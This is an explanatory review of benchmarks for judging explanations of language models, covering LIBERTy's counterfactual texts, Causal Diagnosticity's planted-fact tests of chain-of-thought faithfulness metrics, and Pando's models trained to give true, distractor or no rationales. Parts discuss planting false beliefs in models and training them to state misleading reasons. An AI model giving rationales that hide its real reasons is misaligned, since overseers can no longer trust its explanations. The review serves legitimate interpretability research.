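The best-performing method uses a DeBERTa network fine-tuned to predict the same label as the explained model, and treats two texts as similar if this network represents them similarly. Its advantage was much larger when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, where it had an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. For GPT-4o, it had an error of 0.48 and an order-faithfulness of 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.68 from matching on concept probabilities. A user who wants to explain a large commercial model should therefore expect less from this method than its average performance suggests.

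Concept erasure removes information about a concept from the model's internal representation and records how the output changes. LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. Toker and colleagues could apply it only to the disease dataset, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only to the three fine-tuned models. LEACE was only slightly worse than counterfactuals written by a language model, which averaged 0.59 and 0.47 on the same dataset and models. Matching with the task-trained network averaged 0.29 and 0.79.

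Order-faithfulness for language-model counterfactuals varied widely. It was 0.71 for DeBERTa on the nurse interviews and 0.10 for Llama on the disease posts. The average of 0.49 resembles the result of guessing, but random ordering would not produce a score as low as 0.10. One possible cause of that low score is ties, which would occur if Llama gave exactly the same output for several edited texts.

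### Why language-model counterfactuals won on CEBaB and lost here

Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB. They asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review while keeping confounders (concepts that affect both the changed concept and the text) fixed. This gave an average error of 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. CEBaB's references are minimal edits by people, and a language model asked for a minimal edit produces something very similar, especially when the text is short. LIBERTy's references follow from equations that the language model has no access to. In the example above, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the counterfactuals for this test, would have had to guess that a master's degree brings a certificate but no volunteering. Matching has an advantage because it retrieves texts that the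 same equations produced, in which applicants with a master's degree already tend to have the certificates and experience that go with it.

Toker and colleagues go too far in concluding that tests with human-written counterfactuals measure how well a model imitates human editing and do not assess causal effects. CEBaB records how the explained model responds when a review changes from good food to bad, and a method that predicts this response captures something about the model. But success on CEBaB does not show that the method can predict what happens when a change has further consequences.

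The reversal also clarifies a theorem by Gat and colleagues that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful on average. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the same expected prediction as a real intervention. Gemini's edits evidently did not meet this condition, since they scored 0.61 for overall rankings, where 1 is perfect.

A mismatch between the two language models may have contributed. GPT-4o wrote the originals and Gemini rewrote them, so the pairs may also differ in the models' styles, much as GPT-4o's edits differed from the original film reviews in their typos. The choice of prompt seems to matter less. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV dataset and state that the best was the one that told Gemini which concepts to fix and which might change as a result. In their results, however, another prompt did slightly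 better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. Both prompts did much worse than the best matching method.

### When a model ignores a concept

LIBERTy can also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in all class probabilities, then averages the total over many texts. It is 0 if the output never changes and 2 if the model always switches from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. For the nurse interviews, the scores were:

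| | Gender | Age | Race | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| T5 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.421 | 0.569 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 0.691 | 1.308 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.724 | 1.203 |
| True effect in the equations | 1.271 | 1.154 | 0.484 | 1.232 |

The last row gives each concept's effect on the actual label in LIBERTy's causal model. Gender has a true effect of 1.271, but GPT-4o's sensitivity to it was 0.594.

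This gap does not show whether an explanation of GPT-4o is good. If gender has little effect on GPT-4o's output, a faithful explanation should report a small effect, and one that reported 1.271 would be wrong. GPT-4o was not trained on these interviews, so there is no reason to expect its output to follow the equations. For the fine-tuned models, a gap does show that they failed to learn the true relationships in training, but an explanation should reveal that fault.

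Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Llama respond weakly to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to avoid bias. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.724, which is above the true effect and the highest of the five models. Llama was as insensitive to the nurse's department as to gender, so its low scores are not evidence of special caution about demographics. GPT-4o responded far less to age than to department, which fits the bias explanation, but it also responded weakly to a non-demographic concept, the nurse's type of licence (0.279, against a true effect of 0.572).

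### How exact is the ground truth?

Toker and colleagues call their measured effects exact because they hold everything fixed except the chosen concept and its consequences. This claim requires running GPT-4o at temperature zero. If the model generated words partly at random, the original and counterfactual texts could differ for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Temperature zero does not guarantee this in practice. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Depending on the task, all ten responses were identical for 0% to 46% of the questions. Across the models they tested, longer outputs varied more, and LIBERTy's texts are long. Atil and colleagues suspect the variation comes from the methods providers use to run models efficiently, since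 a small Llama model run on their own hardware without those methods gave the same output every time.

The saved texts are fixed, so each pair still has a definite difference in the explained model's output, but the concept may not have caused every difference between the texts. Researchers could estimate the size of this problem by regenerating original CVs with nothing changed and measuring how much the explained model's output changes. They could also generate several counterfactuals for each CV and average the effects, much as CHIVE, a later project, resamples a model's answers to edited prompts.

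Even if decoding were perfectly repeatable, other parts of the text could change, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole text and one altered detail in its instructions can affect any later sentence. In the published counterfactual for the digital marketer, Toker and colleagues raised her socioeconomic status from low to medium and changed no other listed concept. The new statement mentions her medium socioeconomic background, but it also says she has led teams and increased client engagement, neither of which the original mentions. If a model rates the new statement higher, the reason could be her leadership experience.

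A published nurse interview has a similar problem. Changing the nurse from male to female also causes a move from a psychiatric department to intensive care. The licence type stays the same, but the original nurse first trained for a higher one, while the counterfactual nurse trained for this one from the start.

LIBERTy counts these differences as part of the concept's effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. The reference is therefore correct for measuring how the model responds when this process receives a different status, but less reliable for judging whether status itself affects the model's response. Averaging over many CVs should remove accidental differences, but not those that GPT-4o introduces regularly, such as more impressive careers for higher-status applicants. LIBERTy does at least avoid the typo problem in RATE, because GPT-4o wrote both texts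 in each pair.

Toker and colleagues also asked 13 people to check a sample of the texts, and they found that 94.2% of the concept values were stated or could be inferred. The figure was 100% for the disease posts and 97.9% for the nurse interviews, but only 84.7% for the CVs. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily. If neither text in a pair expresses the concept that changed, the measured effect can come only from other differences in wording.

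An example from the annotators' instructions shows another way a change can fail. The original list of details includes no volunteering for the applicant, and the counterfactual adds it. But the original text already says he volunteered at a local care facility, so the change adds little.

The annotators also rated how likely it was that the same person would have written both texts in a parallel world where only the listed concepts differed. The average was 4.44 out of 5, with the CVs again lowest at 4.07. These ratings support the claim that the pairs are believable, but the explained model may still react to remaining differences in wording that a human reader would overlook.

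Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, describe a similar system with an automatic check. They warn that a language model tends to replace unusual facts with more typical ones, such as giving a high earner high spending when the causal model specifies low spending. Their system extracts the concept values from each finished text, compares them with the intended values, and asks the language model to rewrite the text if they differ. Discarding the failed texts instead would remove mostly rare combinations and distort the dataset. Such a check could have caught the applicant who had already volunteered, but it would have missed the marketer's new leadership experience because leadership is not a concept in the causal model.

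## Causal Diagnosticity: two reasons for the same answer

LIBERTy changes the input and checks whether an explanation predicts the model's response. Causal Diagnosticity, the benchmark in Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), instead keeps the question and answer fixed and supplies two rationales for each answer, one true of the model and one false. It tests faithfulness metrics, the formulas researchers use to score explanations. A metric that works should score the true rationale higher.

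Researchers need such a test because the metrics disagree. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran existing tests on the same models and data. On one task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, always passed two tests and always failed three others, because it gave the same answer whatever the researchers changed. Without ground truth, Parcalabescu and Frank could not tell which test was right.

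### From random scores to planted facts

The idea of diagnosticity comes from Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They defined it as the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

diagnosticity = P(metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Chan and colleagues worked with feature attributions for text classifiers. They paired an attribution from an established method, such as LIME, with one made of random numbers, and assumed that the first was very likely more faithful. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion measures from ERASER, did best, ranking about 74% to 77% of pairs correctly.

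Although random numbers can serve as a bad attribution, random words do not form a rationale. Zaman and Srivastava needed false rationales that read as well as the true ones, so they put different facts into two copies of a model.

Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" One copy receives the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both should answer "No", each for its own reason:

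- Berlin copy: "No, because Berlin is the capital of France."
- London copy: "No, because London is the capital of France."

The Berlin rationale is faithful only to the Berlin copy, and the London rationale only to the London copy. The two are equally fluent and equally wrong about geography, so a metric based on plausibility cannot identify the faithful one.

A researcher then takes the Berlin copy and scores both rationales with the same metric. The pair counts as 1 if the Berlin rationale scores higher, 0 if the London rationale does, and 0.5 if they tie. Diagnosticity is the average over all pairs, so a metric that scores at random would get 0.5.

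### Two ways to plant a fact

Zaman and Srivastava mainly use in-context editing, which puts the planted fact in the prompt and asks the model to use it. The two "copies" are therefore the same network with different prompts.

The alternative, MEMIT, changes the weights in the layers that store a fact, so that the model completes "The capital of France is" with a different name. It can edit thousands of facts at once, but each must fit a template of subject, relation and object, and the method needs tuning for each model. Zaman and Srivastava use it to check their results on three of their four tasks.

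| Task | Example question | Fact in one copy | Fact in the other | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher | Rihanna is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to: Tonga or France? | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | France |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | The grape is a fruit and the countertop is furniture | The countertop is a fruit and the grape is furniture | 2 |
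| Multi-hop reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Genghis Khan had seven children | Genghis Khan had eleven children | Yes |

The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each. The multi-hop task has 200, adapted from StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. GPT-4o wrote the planted facts and rationales for these, and Zaman and Srivastava checked them by hand.

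The analogy task is structured differently from the others. Both copies keep the fact that Paris is a city in France, so a rationale about cities is true for both. The rationale about capitals is false only for the copy in which Lyon is the capital. The benchmark must therefore score that copy, and the faithful rationale is always the one about cities.

For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava supply the rationales themselves, because a model's own explanation might not mention the planted fact.

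### How each metric scores a rationale

Four of the metrics come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who altered a language model's chain of thought and watched its answer:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before reasoning.
- Adding Mistakes inserts an error, for the same purpose.
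- Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, to see whether the extra computation helps even when the text says nothing.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, to see whether the original wording carried hidden information.

Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues did not consider any single test conclusive, since each was meant to rule out only one kind of failure.

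Zaman and Srivastava turn these tests into a score for a single rationale:

score = confidence in the answer with the rationale − confidence with the altered rationale

A larger drop counts as more faithful. For Paraphrasing, where a faithful rationale should survive rewording, the score is 1 minus the drop.

In one published example, the planted fact is that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling. The rationale is that he plays hurling, not baseball. Early Answering cuts the rationale to "Satchel Paige profess", and the model's confidence in "No" falls from 0.96 to 0.05, which gives a score of 0.91.

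CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, estimates two Shapley values for each part of the input, one for its influence on the answer and one for its influence on the explanation. It then scores how similar the two patterns are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (matching). If one word has 80% of the influence on the answer and 20% on the explanation, and a second word has the reverse, the score is 0.47.

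Simulatability measures whether a second, smaller model predicts the answer better with the rationale than without it. An earlier version of the benchmark also tested Counterfactual Edits, which inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them. Zaman and Srivastava dropped it because the model has to write a new explanation after each insertion, so a prepared pair of rationales cannot be used.

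Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could produce an answer and a matching explanation by different internal processes. They also object that the tests of Lanham and colleagues rely on the model needing its reasoning to answer. A model that can answer from the question alone may give the same answer despite a mistake in the rationale, even if the original rationale was accurate. Causal Diagnosticity cannot show what happens inside the network, but it can show whether a metric at least identifies the planted reason.

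### Filler Tokens came first

The table gives diagnosticity with in-context editing, for Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma 2 9B second. The last column counts how often each metric beat another metric of the same type, over all tasks and both models. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works for both explanations written after the answer and chains of thought.

| Metric | FactCheck | Object counting | Multi-hop | Analogy | Wins |
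|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 5 of 8 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 3 of 8 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | | |
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 29 of 32 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 18 of 32 |
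| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 13 of 32 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 12 of 32 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 8 of 32 |

Filler Tokens scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Zaman and Srivastava write that no other metric did so on the multi-hop task, although CC-SHAP's 0.658 for Gemma looks well above chance for 200 pairs.

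Some of the low scores may reflect badly made alterations. A small Llama model wrote the mistakes and paraphrases, and in one example it changed "Tokyo is a city in Japan" to "Tokyo is a city in desert". In another, it was supposed to reword a rationale about whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*, but also added a final answer of "No". Any change in the tested model's confidence could come from that added answer.

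### Ties and minus signs

An earlier version of the paper instead found that paraphrasing was the most reliable metric and that no metric beat 0.5 on every task and model. Between the two versions, Zaman and Srivastava changed how they handled ties and whether they kept the sign of a change in confidence.

The earlier version counted ties as failures, which gave metrics with yes/no results misleadingly low scores. If a share t of pairs tie and the metric guesses on the rest, its expected score under that rule is (1 − t) ÷ 2, not 0.5. Simulatability scored 0.013 on FactCheck with Qwen in the earlier version and 0.501 in the final one. Assuming the underlying results were the same, the metric tied on 97.6% of pairs, was right on 1.3% and was wrong on 1.1%. It was uninformative, but a reader who compared 0.013 with 0.5 would have thought it was almost always wrong.

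Chan and colleagues had the same problem. One of their metrics measures only whether deleting the most important word changes the prediction. It usually doesn't, so most pairs tied, and the metric's diagnosticity was about 8% for one classifier and 10% for the other.

Counting ties as half corrects the scale but cannot make a yes/no metric informative. Zaman and Srivastava compared yes/no and continuous forms of the four Lanham metrics on Qwen. On FactCheck, Filler Tokens scored 0.500 when it measured only whether the answer changed and 0.828 when it measured the change in confidence.

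Simulatability has a deeper problem here, because the second model sees the question and a rationale but not the planted fact. It therefore gives each rationale, Berlin or London, the same score whichever copy the researcher is testing. If it ranks the two correctly for one copy, it must rank them incorrectly for the other, so its average over both copies is exactly 0.5. This problem does not apply to counterfactual simulatability, which uses altered questions such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", where the two rationales imply different answers.

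The minus sign affects the metrics based on confidence. The earlier version used the size of the change and ignored its direction. Suppose the Berlin copy has these levels of confidence in "No":

- 0.98 after the Berlin rationale
- 0.70 after the London rationale, which contradicts its planted fact
- 0.90 when dots replace either rationale

Filler Tokens gives the faithful Berlin rationale 0.08 and the unfaithful London rationale −0.20, so the faithful one scores higher. If the signs are dropped, the London rationale's score becomes 0.20 and the unfaithful one scores higher. This may be why Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893 for Gemma on FactCheck between the two versions.

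Keeping the sign can have the opposite effect on Paraphrasing. If rewording brought both levels of confidence to 0.90, the faithful rationale would score 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the unfaithful one 1 + 0.20 = 1.20. Without signs, the unfaithful one would score 0.80. Paraphrasing fell from 0.609 to 0.425 for Qwen on object counting. The ranking may therefore have reversed more because the sign was kept than because of the ideas behind the two metrics.

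### What Filler Tokens measures here

In the Berlin example, the two Filler Tokens scores differ by 0.08 − (−0.20) = 0.28. The model's confidence after the two rationales, 0.98 and 0.70, differs by the same amount because the confidence with dots cancels out. Filler Tokens therefore ranks the rationales by how confident the model is after each one.

The cancellation is not exact in the main results, because the metric replaces every character with three dots, so a longer rationale leaves more dots. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole rationale with a single set of three dots, diagnosticity on FactCheck rose to 0.948 for Qwen and 0.928 for Gemma. Qwen's score stayed at 0.948 when they used stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks instead, as expected if the filler cancels out.

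A high score therefore shows that the model is more confident when a rationale agrees with its planted fact. It reveals little about what happens when the reasoning disappears, which the test was originally meant to measure. A researcher who has only one explanation cannot rely on this cancellation and must decide how large a drop counts as faithful.

Later work often uses the yes/no form, which did no better than chance in the benchmark. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose a single set of dots because of the benchmark's results, but counted a chain of thought as faithful only if the answer changed. *CASE* (2026) also reports the share of answers that change. This share can measure how often a model depends on having some reasoning present, but not whether that reasoning gives the true reason for the answer.

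### Did the edits take hold?

The ground truth depends on each copy using its planted fact. In FactCheck, an unedited model would answer "Yes" to whether Rihanna is a singer, so the answer "No" is some evidence that the edit worked. In the other three tasks, an unedited model that knows the facts would give the same answer as the edited copies. A copy could therefore ignore its planted fact and still give the intended answer, possibly for a reason that neither rationale states.

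Zaman and Srivastava check the edits with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. If the edit worked, the faithful rationale should have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all pairs in FactCheck, somewhat fewer in the multi-hop and counting tasks, and fewer than half in the analogy task. They suggest that the capitals planted in the analogy task conflicted with facts the models had learned well, and they call that task's results unreliable.

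Yet CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on the analogy task with Gemma, the highest figure in the main table, but 0.318 with Qwen. This may be because the faithful rationale is always about cities and the unfaithful one always about capitals. A metric that consistently scored one wording higher would get close to 1 or close to 0 without detecting any edit. In FactCheck, by contrast, the two rationales differ only in the planted fact.

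The perplexity check has a similar weakness. A model may assign a high probability to "The capital of France is Paris" even after an edit that it uses to answer. With in-context editing, a faithful rationale also repeats words from the prompt, which lowers its perplexity whether or not the model used the fact to answer. A more direct check would be to ask each copy for the capital of France and keep only the pairs in which both give the planted answer.

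Leaving out the analogy task strengthens the main ranking. Filler Tokens wins all 24 of the remaining comparisons, and CC-SHAP wins 8.

The Satchel Paige example suggests that some edits are fragile even in FactCheck. After the cut, the prompt still included the claim that he played hurling, but the model put 95% of its confidence on "Yes, he plays baseball". It may have reverted to the fact it learned before the edit, or the broken word may have disrupted its prediction. When Zaman and Srivastava cut at more natural places, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three of the four tasks.

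Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested planted facts more thoroughly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When they put a false fact in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven that bakes cakes at the wrong temperature. But it often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit, which edits weights similarly to MEMIT, did poorly throughout.

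Causal Diagnosticity requires a model to use a fact for one answer, not to defend it in a debate, so in-context editing may be adequate for plausible facts. Slocum and colleagues had more success with training on synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, although belief in facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. Their method used 40,000 documents per fact, which would be expensive for a benchmark with thousands of edits.

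### When the fact is in the weights

The MEMIT results show how much the scores depend on having the fact in the prompt. On Qwen, the Filler Tokens score fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on FactCheck and from 0.630 to 0.496 on object counting, but rose from 0.561 to 0.768 on the analogy task.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method does not substantially affect the overall results, since the differences outside FactCheck were not statistically significant. The FactCheck result is easy to discount because MEMIT did much worse than in-context editing on the perplexity check there. The object counting result is harder to discount because MEMIT did better on the check for that task. Even so, Filler Tokens fell to chance, and only CC-SHAP, at 0.580, was clearly above chance.

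One explanation is that Filler Tokens mainly detects agreement between the planted fact in the prompt and the rationale below it. In-context editing may instead put CC-SHAP at a disadvantage. Zaman and Srivastava keep the planted facts fixed and exclude them from the scoring, so CC-SHAP cannot count the influence of the words that state the reason.

### Model-written rationales and larger models

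Zaman and Srivastava also let the edited copies of Qwen write their own rationales. Paraphrasing then won 14 of 16 comparisons and Filler Tokens only 7. The table shows how the Filler Tokens score changes with the set-up.

| Filler Tokens on Qwen2.5 | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result (7B) | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| One set of dots | 0.948 | 0.786 | 0.661 | 0.742 |
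| Yes/no scoring | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
| Fact in the weights (MEMIT) | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Model-written rationales | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| Instruction-tuned, 72B | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

Zaman and Srivastava report no statistically significant difference between supplied and model-written rationales, and recommend the supplied ones as cheaper and more consistent. But the drop from 0.828 to 0.485 on FactCheck is large, and model-written rationales are the kind people want to check. In the analogy and counting tasks, these rationales often failed to reflect the edit, so a low score could be due to wrong labels rather than a faulty metric. That explanation is weaker for FactCheck, where the edits did best on the perplexity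 check.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which checks metrics against labels that mark individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, also ranks the metrics differently. On a set of logic questions, Adding Mistakes agreed with the labels better than Early Answering did for three of the four models, whereas Early Answering ranks higher in Causal Diagnosticity.

Model size had no consistent effect. With the larger models, Filler Tokens improved on object counting and fell sharply on the analogy task. The paper's text places the decline in object counting, but its figures show it in the analogy task. Paraphrasing rose from 0.304 to 0.620 on the analogy task and fell from 0.386 to 0.137 on object counting. The two larger models also ran in a compressed form, so size was not the only difference.

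Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may matter as much as size. The instruction-tuned 7B model scored 0.250 lower than the main 7B model on FactCheck and 0.373 higher on the analogy task. The choice of task also mattered in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), where diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. Researchers should therefore test any of these metrics on their own model and task, with rationales like the ones they plan to score.

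## Pando: hidden rules with true, false and missing explanations

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trains rules into the weights of 720 small language models, whereas Causal Diagnosticity usually places the planted fact in the prompt. *Pando* also trains each model to give a true rationale, a distractor rationale or no rationale. An observer then tries to predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and the benchmark measures whether tools that examine the model's internals help more than its rationales do.

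### Building the models

Pando has three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film, and deciding whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields, of which five have two possible values and five are whole numbers. For cars, the fields are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price.

The planted rule is a random decision tree, a series of tests on the fields that ends in "yes" or "no". A tree of depth 1 tests one field, as in one published car model whose rule is to buy the car if it is used. A tree of depth 2 might test the condition and then the price, with one price limit for used cars and another for new ones. The deepest trees test four fields. Zhong and colleagues randomly choose the decision at the end of each branch, but require each tree to give "yes" for 40% to 60% of inputs.

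For each tree, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples. The examples use about 1,000 sentence patterns, and the test uses a pattern that never appears in training. They kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of 2,000 further inputs. The field values are random, which avoids the problem with the income and credit-limit models, where other fields could substitute for the ones in the rule. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of rationale.

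One published input for the used-car model is a white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, in used condition, for $37,259. The model answers "yes". To get a rationale, Zhong and colleagues start the model's reply with "yes, because" and let it continue:

| Training | Continuation of "yes, because" |
|---|---|
| True rationale | "condition = Used" |
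| Distractor rationale | "interior = Cloth" |
| No rationale | nothing |

The published model produced the last row. The other two rows illustrate what models with the same rule would learn to write. A distractor rationale comes from a second random tree with the same depth as the planted one but none of its fields. The answer still comes from the planted rule.

This method can produce rationales that contradict each other. For example, a used car with a cloth interior gets "yes, because interior = Cloth", but a new car with a cloth interior gets "no, because interior = Cloth". An observer who compares several of these rationales could work out that the interior does not determine the answer.

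### The elicitation confounder

Researchers often test interpretability tools by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an investigator with the tool can find it. If the model would reveal the behaviour when asked, the investigator's success does not show that the tool was needed. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a related problem with methods that describe a model's internal activity in words. On datasets that test whether these methods can extract facts, a baseline given only the input text did as well or better.

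Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let X be a new input and Y the explained model's decision on it. The observer has the labelled examples D, the rationale V and the tool's output W. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible observer with the information in brackets:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the rationale and the new input, so a tool can improve the best possible predictions only if it provides information about the decision that the examples and the rationale do not.

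The lower limit is zero because an observer can always ignore the tool. For the upper limit, the best observer picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. The tool can raise accuracy only by changing that probability, and the average gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the size of the change by the amount of information in W.

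If the observer knows that "condition = Used" is the whole rule, the decision on any car is already certain, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can help. If the observer instead thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the tool reveals the answer, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then allows a gain of up to 0.59, although the real gain is 0.5.

The formula is most useful when the information is close to zero, since even a value of 0.005 allows a gain of up to 5 percentage points. It also describes an ideal observer. A real observer may overlook something in the examples, and a tool can help by pointing it out.

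### The test and the tools

The observer in Pando is a pair of language models, which Zhong and colleagues call an agent. Each explained model has 100 test inputs, half with the answer "yes". The agent receives the model's decisions on ten of them, chosen at random. It may also receive the model's rationales or one tool's output for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 writes a hypothesized rule for the model's decisions, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 inputs.

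The main tools are:

- **Gradient:** measures how strongly a small change to each input word would shift the model between "yes" and "no", then adds up the scores for the words in each field.
- **Relevance patching (RelP):** passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the parts that contributed to it.
- **Logit lens:** applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, to show which words it would favour at that point.
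- **Sparse autoencoder:** uses a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each with a short description such as "car brands and models".
- **Circuit tracing:** replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components and draws a graph of how features influence each other and the answer, as described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which estimates the effect of swapping a component's activity for its activity on a different input. Ordinary gradients can estimate this badly in deep networks. RelP reduces the noise by treating some quantities, such as attention weights, as constants. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, its estimates correlated at 0.956 with the results of real swaps, compared with 0.006 for gradients. Pando uses RelP's backward pass to score the input words, without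 a second input.

For the used BMW, RelP scores condition highest (7.85), but the scores for price (6.82) and year (4.80) are fairly close. The logit lens shows "yes" as the leading word by the middle layers, which reveals the answer but not the reason for it. One version of the sparse autoencoder lists features for condition, model year and car brand. Any car description could activate these features, so the agent cannot tell which one mattered.

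### Which information helped

The table shows the percentage of the 90 remaining decisions that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over scenarios and depths. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | True-rationale models | Distractor-rationale models | No-rationale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's rationales | 81.8 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
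| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| *Tree voting (no language model)* | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.1 |

Accuracy in the first row varies by 2 points across columns, even though that agent never sees a rationale. Each column uses different models with different random trees, so fair comparisons are within a column. True rationales raised accuracy by 8.8 points (a normalised simulatability gain of 0.33), and distractor rationales lowered it by 1.9 points (a gain of −0.08).

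True rationales could probably have helped more with a higher token limit. Zhong and colleagues let the model write only ten tokens (words or parts of words) after "because", too few for a rationale with three or four conditions.

Distractor rationales did surprisingly little harm. Given these rationales, GPT-5.1 included distractor fields in its rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. It may have detected the contradictions, or relied more on the labelled examples than on the rationales.

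RelP did best when the rationale was false or missing. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never raised accuracy by more than half a point. Zhong and colleagues say these tools stayed within about 1 point of the examples alone, but circuit tracing was 2.3 points worse on the true-rationale models, possibly because its long output distracted GPT-5.1.

The agents that used tools did not see the rationales. The first column therefore shows that reading a true rationale works better than using a tool, but it does not measure what a tool adds to a true rationale, which is the quantity in the formula.

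Tree voting is a strong competitor to RelP that does not look inside the model. It generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that conflict with the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest on each new input. RelP leads tree voting by 0.2 to 3.1 points, with the smallest gap on the distractor-rationale models, and leads GPT-5.1 with the examples alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points. Tree voting has an advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. Even so, its results show that GPT-5.1 did not get everything it could out of the ten examples. Some of RelP's benefit may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use those examples, and not from information that only the model's internals could provide.

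### Finding the fields but not the rule

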